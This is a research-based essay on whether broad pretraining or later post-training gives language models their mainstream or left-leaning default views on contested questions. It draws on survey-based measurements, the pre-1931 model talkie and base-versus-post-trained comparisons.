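# Does broad pretraining pull language models toward mainstream values, and does that protect or entrench them?

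## How a language model comes to state a view

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people often ask them moral and political questions. Models from competing companies often give similar answers, close to mainstream opinion, sometimes even when the person or company running them would prefer something else. One explanation is that they all learned from much the same enormous body of text. If that is right, mainstream answers may be hard to change, which would make it harder for an owner to use a model for propaganda but also harder to correct the model where mainstream opinion is wrong.

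A model's weights and context determine what it produces. The weights are the billions of numbers set during training, and the context is all the text the model is processing at that moment. The model assigns a probability P(*a* | *w*, *c*) to each possible answer *a*, where *w* stands for the weights and *c* for the context. Getting a different answer requires changing *w* or *c*, and these changes differ a good deal in cost, how long they last and who can make them. The question "Should abortion be legal?" illustrates these differences.

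### One question, four systems

Developers begin by pretraining the model on a very large collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. The model predicts how each document continues, and developers adjust its weights to improve the predictions. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) defines a base model as one that has only been pretrained.

A base model given the abortion question may well not answer it. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common in its training text. The abortion question could lead into a list of debate topics or a newspaper column. The column will probably oppose abortion if it follows the letterhead of a Catholic diocese, and support abortion rights if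 it follows that of a reproductive rights group. Asking what a base model thinks about abortion is therefore a little misleading, because the model has a range of possible continuations, some likelier than others. A researcher who wants an opinion must first build a context in which an opinion comes next, such as a questionnaire or a mock dialogue. Marks and colleagues describe an early version of the mock dialogue, in which fourteen sample conversations with a helpful "Assistant" precede the user's request.

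Only the developer can change this stage, mainly by choosing the text. According to Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, OpenAI showed GPT-3 Wikipedia up to six times as often as other datasets because it thought Wikipedia was the better source. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) warns that the training text of recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may contain the output of other language models, so a new base model may have picked up some opinions from older assistants. This makes it harder to study pretraining in isolation.

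Post-training changes the weights again to turn the base model into an assistant. The developer first trains the model on prompts paired with good responses, so that it responds to a question with an answer. Timoneda cites work in which about 13,000 such pairs, or even 1,000, were enough for the model to do this on new prompts. The next step is reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes several answers to each prompt, human raters rank them, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. The developer then adjusts the assistant's weights to make answers that the reward model scores highly more likely.

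Ranking answers requires a standard for deciding, for example, whether a plain "yes" on abortion is better than a fair account of both sides. Developers write documents to settle such matters. Anthropic states in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role in training Claude and directly shapes its behaviour. Under what Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model, post-training mostly refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many that the base model can already enact.

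Models now reply to the abortion question, but often without giving a view. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reproduces an exchange in which Claude said that reasonable people disagree about abortion, took no side, and offered factual information instead. Timoneda asked six current systems "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed each twice for a direct answer. When the user had revealed nothing about themselves, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemma 4 never gave a view of their own, Grok 4.3 almost never did, and GPT-5.5 nearly always did. GPT-5.5's first answers averaged 6.79 on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

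Much of this reticence seems to appear during post-training. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) asked three base models and their post-trained versions to support or oppose politicians' posts, with "neutral" as an option. Neutral answers rose in all three pairs, from 3.1 to 22.1 percent for Gemma, from 0 to 11.4 percent for Llama and from 5.1 to 16.2 percent for Qwen. The models are fairly small, and the posts covered many subjects besides abortion.

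The third system is the same assistant with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the operator places ahead of every conversation. The prompt changes only *c*, and *w* stays fixed. A diocese that runs a chatbot on its website could write "answer in line with Catholic teaching", and the instruction would apply to every conversation until someone deleted it. Both model developers and the businesses that build on their models write system prompts. Anthropic says that, for political neutrality, it rewards balanced responses in training and also asks for them in the system prompt of every conversation on Claude.ai.

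Post-training determines how much authority a system prompt has. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) sets out a ranking of instructions, in which a few hard rules apply to everyone and a larger set of defaults applies unless a business or user asks for something else. Explicit instructions may change even the model's point of view, within safety limits. Ordinary users' messages are also part of the context *c*.

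The fourth system is a fine-tuned assistant, meaning that somebody has trained the finished assistant further on a comparatively small dataset. Suppose the diocese collects a few thousand questions with answers that follow its teaching and trains a copy of the assistant on them. The copy could then oppose abortion without a system prompt, because the training changed its weights. The developer's original assistant stays the same. Fine-tuning is mechanically the same operation as post-training, but differs in who does it and on what scale.

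Some developers let paying customers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers, where the company can inspect the data and refuse the job. If a developer publishes the weights for download (the model then has open weights), anyone can fine-tune the model without this check. For example, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, fine-tuned four small open models, each from a different developer, on eight datasets each, using methods that save computation by adjusting only part of the network.

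### How researchers measure a stated view

The simplest way to measure a model's views is a questionnaire with fixed answers. Many studies use the Political Compass Test, a website with 62 propositions and four possible responses, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The site converts the responses into an economic and a social score, each between −10 and +10. Kamal and colleagues point out that the formula it uses is not public.

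Post-trained assistants often don't pick an answer in this format. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the propositions and the four options without insisting on a choice. Four of the models never picked an option, and even the most compliant model didn't pick one about a quarter of the time. Of the 100 unusable replies the researchers read, 95 emphasised the model's inability to express an opinion and 63 contained arguments for both sides. Ten of the twelve earlier studies they reviewed had forced a choice, usually by adding an instruction to pick one option. Röttger and colleagues also tried this, with increasingly forceful prompts. The last included a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die.

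The alternative is to let the model write freely and have a person, or another model, judge where the text stands. Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, did this with items from the World Values Survey, a long-running international opinion poll. Open answers are closer to how people use chatbots, but the judge can make mistakes, and the answers can contradict the ones the model gives in multiple-choice format. In Röttger and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with the same 19 when writing short opinion pieces. A Mistral model did the same for 23 propositions.

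Those models date from 2023, but the problem persists in newer ones. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, ran both formats on newer models, with questions on ten topics that included abortion, immigration and gun control. Across seven open-weight models, the two sets of scores correlated only moderately (r = 0.58) and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6 percent of cases. The researchers also swapped one side's vocabulary for the other's, for example "illegal immigrants" for "undocumented migrants". The open-weight models then changed sides in 16.9 percent of matched pairs, and three closed models did so in 4.2 percent.

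A third method compares a model's answers to survey questions with people's answers. Researchers work out how the model's answers to each question divide among the options, then measure how far that division is from the one found in a group such as Americans over 65. Averaged over many questions, these distances show which group's opinions the model's answers most resemble. That group may not be the one that shares the model's most frequent answers. If 60 percent of a population would keep abortion legal and a model answers "legal" every time, it matches the majority on that question but doesn't reflect the other 40 percent.

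The same model can look partisan on a questionnaire and balanced in conversation. Suppose a model gives "agree" a probability of 52 percent and "disagree" 48 percent on some proposition. Researchers often set a model to return its most likely answer every time, as Röttger and colleagues did, and with that setting it will agree on every run. If it leans slightly in the same political direction on a few dozen propositions, it will score as a committed partisan. If the question is open-ended, the model may present both sides and decline to choose, and a scorer who puts such replies at the midpoint will rate it as centrist.

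Timoneda shows that a score near the midpoint can hide positions far from it. DeepSeek's model gave no view in 76 percent of its answers on abortion, and scoring those answers at 5 makes it look moderate. When it did take a position, it averaged 0.09 with strongly conservative users and rose as high as 8.21 with others. Developers' own tests of balance measure something different. Anthropic's test uses paired prompts that ask for opposing positions and checks whether the model treats both equally. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent on it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, as The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* reports. A model could score that high and still place well to the left on the Political Compass, and both results could be correct.

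Röttger and colleagues conclude that claims about a model's opinions should be limited to the setting in which those opinions were measured. That seems right, but forced-choice tests still have some value because people also force choices in ordinary use, as when a user demands a one-word answer or a company has a model sort job applications. Any claim about a model's default view, meaning the position it states when nothing in the conversation asks for another, therefore needs to specify the format in which the model stated it.

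### Four claims of fact and two of value

The idea that broad pretraining pulls models toward mainstream values, for good or ill, combines several claims that people often accept or reject together:

1. Models from different developers share a default view on many contested questions, and it lies near the mainstream.
2. The default comes from pretraining.
3. A thin prompt, meaning a short instruction or label such as "answer as a conservative", cannot overturn it.
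4. Cheap fine-tuning can overturn it.
5. The default protects people against the misuse of models.
6. The default entrenches the values of the present.

The first four claims are factual, and some could be true while others are false. Models from different developers might share a default because the developers hire similar raters and write similar rules, in which case pretraining would explain little of the similarity. Outsiders find this hard to settle because, as Timoneda notes, developers disclose only part of what they do between pretraining and release. The claims about prompts and fine-tuning are also separate. A prompt works through the context and fine-tuning through the weights, so a model's default could persist despite a one-line instruction but change after an afternoon of further training.

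Claims 5 and 6 are evaluative, and they depend on the factual claims. If any operator can remove a default with one sentence, the default protects nobody and probably entrenches little. A default that is hard to remove hinders anyone who wants to depart from the mainstream, in any direction. If a language model had been trained on the public writing of 1950, when much of the world criminalized homosexuality, its default might have hindered an operator who wanted propaganda crueller than the prevailing view. People at risk from that propaganda would have been safer that same year. But the default would also have hindered every reformer who wanted help arguing for repeal, and the harm would have fallen mostly on gay people over the following decades, as readers and later models learned from the model's answers.

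## Whose consensus the models lean toward

To call a model's default "mainstream" leaves open whose mainstream it is. The default could sit close to the views of ordinary voters and far from those of specialists, or the other way round. People who speak of a consensus in language models could have at least five things in mind:

1. The public median. If a representative sample of a population answered a question, and a researcher lined the answers up from one extreme to the other, this would be the answer in the middle. On a yes-or-no question it is the majority's answer. It differs between countries and changes over time.
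2. Expert opinion, meaning what most people trained in the relevant field believe.
3. The weight of text, meaning the position that occurs most often in the training corpus, with a passage counting twice if the model saw it twice. People who publish a lot count for more here than people who don't write.
4. Developer preference, meaning the answers that a company's written rules and its human raters reward during post-training.
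5. The several-sides norm, under which a good answer to a disputed question sets out the main positions and endorses none of them. This is a rule about how to answer, so a model could apply it to any question at all.

### How the five come apart

On many questions, expert opinion, public opinion, published writing and developers' preferences coincide, so it is hard to tell from a model's answer which of them it follows. For example, doctors, most of the public and most medical writing agree that the standard childhood vaccines are safe, and developers have good reason to reward that answer. Only a norm of presenting several sides would lead to a different answer, because it would give vaccine sceptics equal room, and most people would regard that as a mistake.

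Climate change is similar on the question of whether humans are causing it, but not on how much to worry or to pay. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) put 17 questions from a German government survey to 31 models and compared their answers with those of a representative sample of 2,552 Germans. Seven of the questions measure feelings, such as concern about the environment future generations will inherit, and ten measure how people think about the environment. Nineteen models scored above the average German on both sets, and four scored below on both. The differences were modest, with 22 models within one standard deviation of the survey average.

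The researchers also asked how many euros emitting a ton of CO2 should cost. Most models gave figures between 50 and 200, while the German Environment Agency estimates the damage at 300 euros. So the typical model was somewhat greener than the German public and much less green than the agency's economists. The agency's estimate depends partly on a value judgment about how much weight to give people in the future. Eleven models answered about 100 euros or less, not far from the 73-euro average price of emission permits at European auctions in 2025. This may reflect how often each figure appears in the training text, since news stories and company reports probably quote the market price more often than the damage estimate, but Kunkel and colleagues did not test that.

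Expert opinion is less useful on abortion. Doctors know how risky a procedure is, but no professional training settles what a pregnant woman or a fetus is owed. The public median depends heavily on the country. Users often get the several-sides norm, which developers seem to apply to different degrees. In *MillStone*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked leading models to choose between two positions on disputed American issues. Claude Opus 4 refused in 37.8 percent of its answers on legalizing abortion and in 83.3 percent on gun control. In Timoneda's test, GPT-5.5 nearly always took a side on abortion. The two models are from different years and faced different questions, but both learned from similar web text, so the difference in willingness to answer probably comes from their developers. The norm is also rather weak in Claude, whose refusals mostly disappeared when Triedman and Shmatikov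 put any arguments, even evenly balanced ones, before the question.

Economists can estimate how a higher top tax rate would affect investment, but how much growth to give up for more equality depends on one's values. *Left Leaning Models* (2025) reports a conjoint experiment on language models, in which a researcher varies several features of a policy independently to estimate how much each one affects the respondent's judgment. The models gave extra weight to public debt when they judged tax policies and to inflation when they judged monetary policy, which seems sensible. The paper concludes that the models lean left on economic policy and that the results are very consistent across models. But "left" needs a reference point. A position to the left of the median American voter might be ordinary in Denmark, and it might or might not be to the left of the median economist.

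The moral status of animals raises a problem for weighing text, because there may be no single fact about which view a corpus supports on such a question. Most people eat meat, so the median public view is clearly that doing so is acceptable. A web corpus contains a huge number of recipes that treat meat as an ingredient without arguing for it, while a large share of the explicit arguments presumably comes from people who object. The weight of text favours eating meat if recipes count, but may well not if only passages that address the moral question do. A model learns from both kinds of text in pretraining, and a request for a dinner plan will draw on different passages than a request for an argument.

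### How far rival models agree

On scientific questions that divide the public, models from competing developers mostly side with scientists. xAI has tried to move its model Grok away from the answers other models give. Yet *Consensus machines*, a November 2025 essay by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather in The Climate Brink, observes that even Grok is surprisingly consistent in giving accurate answers about climate change, vaccines, evolution and genetically modified organisms. This observation comes from watching people use Grok on X, not from a controlled test, and it covers only factual questions. On the German attitude questions, both Grok models were among the six that scored lowest, so a model can accept the science of climate change and still express less concern about the environment than its rivals do.

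The models' agreement with scientists is also less consistent than the best-known topics suggest. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes an audit in which researchers asked chatbots health questions written to push them toward misinformation, and about half the answers were problematic. The chatbots did best on cancer and vaccines and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition, according to Rediff's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Provide Inaccurate Health Advice* (2026).

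We would expect this ranking if models follow experts only where experts dominate the training text. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) argue in *Large language models eroding science understanding* that chatbots usually reproduce mainstream science because, in technical fields, the mainstream dominates the internet. Medical bodies have published a great deal about vaccines and largely agree. Much of the writing about nutrition and fitness comes from people selling something, and the advice is contradictory. A model that couldn't tell the two kinds of text apart would do well on vaccines and badly on nutrition.

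Religion is harder to explain in this way. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) compares the confidence that people and models express in religious and scientific beliefs. People rated religious beliefs at 5.39 on average and scientific ones at 5.93. Models rating their own confidence gave scientific beliefs 5.48 to 6.07, much as people did, but gave religious beliefs only 2.10 to 3.38. When the researchers had the same kind of model answer as a particular participant, its ratings of religious beliefs rose to between 5.08 and 5.49. So the models had learned roughly how confident religious people are, but their default was far below the public average. The web contains plenty of devotional writing, so a count of passages doesn't obviously predict this. The influence of academic writing might explain it, as might developers' preferences about what an assistant should profess to believe.

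The best evidence on agreement across broader questions of value comes from Triedman and Shmatikov. They took 107 disputed issues from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website that collects arguments for and against, and put each to the models in six neutral wordings. On 21 of the issues, all the models that answered the full set gave the same answer at least 95 percent of the time. Some of these issues have a scientific side, such as whether employers should be able to require vaccination, although no study of vaccines can establish what an employer may demand. Others, such as school book bans and whether golf is a sport, have hardly any scientific content. Every model also agreed, in every answer, that AI is beneficial for society, though many people have doubts about this.

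The models differed widely on other issues, including the ethics of drone warfare, compulsory school uniforms and fighting in ice hockey. All of them consistently rated Ronald Reagan an effective president except Claude Opus 4, which split evenly. Individual models were firm more often than the group was unanimous. In 38.6 percent of model-issue pairs, the model chose one side at least 95 percent of the time, though the forced choice between two positions may exaggerate that firmness. Rival models seem to share a default on some questions of value but not others, and to agree less reliably on these questions than on well-documented science.

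Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. *The One-Word Census* (2026) tested 105 models from more than twenty developers on prompts that have many equally good answers. On one prompt, 95 percent of all answers were "oak". Asked for a condiment, the models mostly answered ketchup, and 91 percent of the other answers were mustard. If models converge this strongly when no answer is best, they could also converge on a moral question for reasons unrelated to its merits.

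An obvious reason is that developers trained all modern models, directly or indirectly, on the web. This makes the models closely related, as Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) point out in *Introducing talkie*. Agreement among a hundred such models is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred independent witnesses. Even a single model's consensus, according to The Climate Brink, is whatever the data and later training make most likely given the prompt, not a vote of experts. The essay still expresses hope that such models could draw a divided public back toward shared facts.

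### Models trained only on old text

It is hard to tell whether a model's answers depend on today's text, today's experts or the truth, because the text and the experts agree on so much and, as far as anyone can tell, are right about it. One way to separate them would be to train a model only on writing from before 1931. If the model endorsed the moral views common in that writing, this would suggest that a model's default views follow its training text. If it arrived at modern views anyway, something else would have to explain them, perhaps an ability to reason from principles that people already accepted in 1930.

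Several teams have trained such models, mainly for historical research. Levine and colleagues built talkie from English books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, whose training text ends just before the First World War. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) describes Ranke-4B, a family of models with different cutoffs. Kocur trained three much smaller models on Polish text (*Wieszcz-XIX*, 2026). In the table below, a token is a word or part of a word.

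| Model | Parameters | Unique training text | Latest text |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version |
| Polish models | 47, 107 and 349 million | about 6.7 billion tokens | 1918 |

The most direct evidence about the moral views of such a model concerns talkie. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) examines whether talking to a model from 1930 would change how people today see the past. The study needed moral questions that made sense in both periods, so the researchers took eight from old Gallup polls and four from the General Social Survey, an American survey with relevant questions going back to 1972. They turned each into an unfinished sentence with no moral vocabulary. For example,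 a 1936 poll question about married women earning money became a sentence about a wife who takes a paid job when her husband can already support the household. The model supplied a one-word judgment and then a short reason. The researchers repeated this 25 times for each item and model, and gave priority to the side that came up most often.

The twelve items were paid work by married women, contraception, the death penalty, physical punishment of children, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, sex before marriage, same-sex relations, women in high political office, police permits for buying a gun, and employing an openly homosexual teacher. Talkie's and GPT-5.5's answers were on opposite sides for ten of them.

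Some of talkie's answers are recognizably of their time. It answered that the death penalty for murder is "justifiable" because murder is so dreadful that no punishment could be too severe, and that spanking a child who misbehaves is "justifiable" because it keeps the child from doing worse. It also answered that interracial marriage is "unsuccessful" because racial differences are "hostile to harmony in marriage". Yakura and colleagues note that the model's answers on euthanasia and physical punishment fell on both sides, so a single verdict on either topic does not show the full range of its answers.

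In 94 of 300 attempts, GPT-5.5 commented on the question without taking a position, and the researchers then restricted it to two options. Without that restriction, the norm of presenting several sides would have removed part of the contrast. People who talked to GPT-5.5 in the study mostly found its views familiar and close to their own, although some objected to what they saw as a liberal bias in its emphasis on autonomy, equality and preventing harm.

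The ten-out-of-twelve result shows that a model trained on old text can give the older answer to questions on which opinion has changed a great deal since 1930. It doesn't estimate how much the two models disagree about morality in general, because Yakura and colleagues picked contested topics and, for the General Social Survey, deliberately prioritized questions on which American opinion had moved furthest. Both models would presumably condemn theft and cruelty.

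The old side may not have been the public median of 1930. To check, the researchers compared talkie's verdicts with the oldest available polls and found agreement on five of the eight Gallup items. The polls date from 1936 to 1969, so some mismatches could reflect real changes in opinion after talkie's cutoff, but others could arise because print never matched public opinion. Yakura and colleagues warn that surviving text over-represents literate people with ties to institutions. Library books make up 97.7 percent of TypewriterLM's corpus, and farm labourers in 1900 were unlikely to have written any. Göttlich and colleagues relay a similar caution that archives survive unevenly and later decisions about what to digitize add further selection, so a model built on them is never a neutral reconstruction.

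The models' dates can also mislead. Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) points out that 1930 is only the latest year of talkie's text. Most of TypewriterLM's text is from the nineteenth century. Either model's judgments therefore blend the views of several generations. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) add that people in 1876 differed from one another as much as people do now, and that training a single model on their writings may flatten those differences.

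The evidence on the other models' moral views is more limited. Kocur warns that the Polish models reproduce the prejudices of their period, including antisemitic statements. Göttlich and colleagues report that models like Ranke-4B reproduce a period's beliefs and moral judgments more reliably than modern models instructed to stay in character. Luo and colleagues mainly tested whether TypewriterLM understands language and stays within its knowledge cutoff, using 2,344 historical events. These findings are consistent with the talkie result, but none comes from a comparable test on a fixed list of moral questions.

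Talkie's training also included modern material. Levine and colleagues drew their first post-training examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's replies and trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They accept that this inevitably makes its behaviour less faithful to the period. After post-training, an earlier, smaller version wrote in listicles. The problem is common. For example, Willison (2026) recounts in *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model* that Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini wrote the model's practice conversations. Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. Claude wrote some of the instructions, but every response in the training set used only words from the old source passage, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this".

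Later facts leaked into the pretraining text too, usually through wrongly dated documents or modern introductions to old books. The earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list his legislation, and the 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Kocur estimates that later text remaining in the transcribed literary works makes up between 0.04 and 0.38 percent of the Polish corpus.

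These flaws make it harder to treat talkie's answers as the views of 1930, but they explain little of its disagreement with GPT-5.5. A modern judge and leaked modern text should both have pulled talkie toward modern verdicts, yet it still gave the opposite verdict to GPT-5.5 on ten questions. It is unclear how much of the post-training affected those verdicts, because Yakura and colleagues describe the talkie they used as instruction-tuned in one appendix and as not instruction-tuned in another.

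A more serious problem is that GPT-5.5 differs from talkie in much more than its training data. It is far more capable and went through much more extensive post-training. Someone who thinks that good reasoning leads toward modern moral views could reply that talkie simply reasons badly. The study gives this reply a little support, because participants caught talkie endorsing equality in the abstract and then judging particular groups in ways that contradicted it. Plenty of reformers before 1931 noticed the same inconsistency in the people around them, and talkie's training corpus presumably includes their books. A much stronger model trained on the same text might give their arguments more weight.

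A better test could use a model that Levine and colleagues have already built, a twin of talkie with the same architecture and training compute but trained on modern web text. Underwood and colleagues included both models in a benchmark of how well models represent the period from 1831 to 1930. Talkie's base model correctly identified the sentence or phrase missing from a passage 39.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for the twin. Changing only the corpus made a large difference to which continuations the model assigned high probability to. Yakura and colleagues name the twin as the closer comparison for future work, and giving both models the twelve moral items from their study would show how much of the disagreement remains when size and architecture are equal.

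## Whether the lean comes from pretraining or from later training

Talkie and GPT-5.5 were pretrained on different text, but they also went through different post-training, so comparing them can't show which stage gives a modern model its default view. The answer matters to anyone who wants to change that view, because pretraining a large model from scratch is expensive, whereas a developer can repeat post-training on the same base model with new examples and rules.

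### What each hypothesis predicts

Most of the evidence concerns politics, where studies usually place post-trained models left of centre. If the lean comes from the pretraining text, a base model should already lean the same way, most strongly on issues where the text is most one-sided, and post-training should add little beyond a conversational style. If the lean comes from the example answers, raters and developer's rules used in post-training, base models should have no consistent lean, and different post-training on the same base model should produce different views.

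A base model could score near the centre on average because it gives moderate answers, because it argues for the left half the time and for the right the other half, or because it doesn't understand the questionnaire and answers at random. A centrist score therefore doesn't necessarily support the hypothesis that the lean comes from post-training. A model that can argue for either side has learned a great deal about politics from its pretraining text.

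### The politics of the training text

Most developers keep their training data private, so *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) covers three models with published corpora: OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. The corpora barely overlap, so shared documents can't explain any similarity between them. The researchers drew random samples of roughly 175,000 to 474,000 documents from each of four pretraining datasets (OLMo 3 has two), excluding collections of code and mathematics. They also examined two of OLMo 3's post-training datasets, one of example answers and one of preferences between answers.

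Two language models labelled each document left, right or neutral, and one of them broke the tie when they disagreed about the side. Their instructions were to consider vocabulary ("death tax" or "estate tax"), the positions taken and what the document left out. "Neutral" covered both nonpolitical documents and political ones with no evident side. On news articles that people had already labelled, the pair identified 75 percent of the right-leaning articles but only 59 percent of the left-leaning ones, so the counts probably understate the left's share.

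Only about 5.4 percent of the pretraining documents took a political side. Among those, there were between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The post-training data contained less political text, about 2.5 percent, but it leaned further left, with ratios of 6.28 to one in the example answers and 4.46 to one in the preference data. If one-sided text makes a model one-sided, both stages could contribute to the lean.

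Ceron and colleagues had another language model judge whether documents supported or opposed eight policies. They scored each corpus on each policy as (*S* − *O*)/(*S* + *O*), where *S* is the number of documents in support and *O* the number opposed, so scores run from −1 to 1. In Falcon's corpus, 839 documents supported more environmental protection and 217 opposed it, a score of 0.59. On tougher law and order, 705 were in support and 919 opposed, a score of −0.13. To compare the models with the text issue by issue, the researchers also scored the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting guides. They used 72 versions of each statement, some negated or reversed, and collected 30 answers to each version.

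Across the eight issues, the base models' scores mostly rose and fell with those of their pretraining data. The correlation was 0.91 or 0.92 for OLMo 3, depending on the dataset, and 0.88 for Falcon. For Pythia, which gave many invalid answers, it was 0.66 and not statistically significant. For OLMo 3's post-trained versions, the correlation with their own post-training data was 0.93 to 0.96, only slightly higher than the base model's correlation with its pretraining data.

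These correlations support the pretraining hypothesis less than their size suggests. A correlation measures how closely the patterns of two sets of scores match, regardless of how large the scores are. A base model that leaned very slightly left on the environment and not at all on policing could correlate with its corpus as strongly as a model with much stronger leanings. The base models' stances were rather weak. Pythia had no statistically significant stance on four of the eight issues, and Falcon and the OLMo 3 base model each had none on two.

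The four pretraining datasets also resemble one another closely, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would probably match another model's corpus almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their results are associations and don't show that changing the data would change the model in proportion. Some causal link must exist, since a base model learns only from its training text. But the model's lean may depend on something other than the number of documents on each side. For example, the model might give more weight to text that resembles a questionnaire, or to whichever side writes more often in the style of a direct answer.

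### The same models before and after post-training

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, compared base models with their post-trained versions. To place people and models on the same scale, they first had 43 deployed models answer 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, an American survey of 60,000 people. The models answered as if they were US voters, supporting or opposing each proposal. The researchers did the same with the 2024 survey.

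They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of answers that varied most across respondents. Low scores on this sum reflected Democratic views and high scores Republican ones. On the 2022 survey, strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. The researchers scored the models' answers the same way, and every model fell below zero. GPT-4o and a few others were considerably further left than the average strong Democrat. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, among the least liberal models, scored close to the average weak Democrat.

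That single score accounts for only 32 percent of the variation in answers, and it obscures some unusual combinations of views. Mistral Large, for example, gave liberal answers on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on policing. Results also depend on the task. When Aldahoul and colleagues had the models vote on bills as members of Congress, the models' positions covered nearly the whole gap between the parties, perhaps partly because a bill's description often doesn't make clear which party favours it.

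For the comparison with base models, the researchers used Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each version answered the questions ten times, five with "support" listed first and five with "oppose" first, and the researchers kept its most frequent answer to each question. The base models' scores all fell within about a point of the average for voters who identify with neither party, except Llama's score on the 2022 survey, which was −1.73, between the averages for weak and strong Democrats.

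All three post-trained versions scored further left, by these amounts:

| Model | Shift on the 2022 survey | Shift on the 2024 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.4 points | 3.0 points |
| Falcon 3 | 2.9 points | 2.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.0 point | 1.6 points |

After post-training, the models' scores were close together. In 2022 they clustered around −2.75, compared with −3.06 for strong Democrats, and in 2024 they ranged from −1.84 to −2.66, compared with −2.53. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces the lean or substantially amplifies it. It may have introduced the lean in Qwen and Falcon, but Llama's base model was already more than halfway from zero to its final 2022 score, which looks more like amplification.

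The researchers also report that post-training made the models more consistent. They coded each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then calculated the variance across the questions. The base models mixed liberal and conservative answers nearly evenly, so their variance was at least as high as the median voter's (about 0.79). After post-training, the variance fell to about the level of strong partisans, who averaged 0.61.

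This result mostly follows from the leftward shift, so it would be a mistake to count the two as separate findings. If all the answers are +1 or −1 and their average is *m*, the variance is 1 − *m*². An even mix gives an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A respondent with 80 percent liberal answers has an average of −0.6 and a variance of 0.64. A model that starts with an even mix can hardly move far left without becoming more "consistent" in this sense.

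The base models' answers may also reflect response habits rather than political views. The researchers dropped a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version always chose whichever option came first. The other three gave the same answer in both orders more than 85 percent of the time, so they didn't share that habit, but they could still have tended to say "support" to almost anything. The survey asks about banning assault rifles and also about making concealed-carry permits easier to get, and a model that supported both would score closer to the centre without having any view on guns. Ceron and colleagues' test guards against this by including reversed wordings, and base models still showed a weak lean.

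### Which part of post-training matters

The comparison above treats post-training as a single step. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of training on example answers separately from the effect of the preference training that follows. They trained four base models, two from Llama 3 and two from Qwen 3, and repeatedly tested them along the way with 550 questions about 11 contested topics. GPT-4o judged how far each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

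The example answers had a large effect early in training. In WildChat, a set of real conversations with ChatGPT, about 72 percent of the relevant answers were neutral. In Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, 67 percent of the relevant answers supported the topic at hand. When the researchers trained the smaller Llama on WildChat, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, nearly reaching its peak within the first 9 percent of training. When they trained it on Alpaca, that probability barely changed, and the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. The same base model thus acquired different stances from two datasets that developers use mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

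This is what the post-training hypothesis predicts. It also suggests how rival models could become alike through post-training alone. WildChat's answers came from an OpenAI model, so a developer who trains a new model on them passes on the OpenAI model's habits, including its caution about politics.

The next step, preference training, changed the models' stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues used two popular datasets and three methods: PPO, which trains a separate reward model; DPO, which learns directly from pairs of preferred and rejected answers; and SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO. They describe the resulting changes as minimal. That is fair for abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13 with the dataset they tabulate. But it understates the change on climate change, where support rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, more than Alpaca had moved the smaller Llama on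 immigration.

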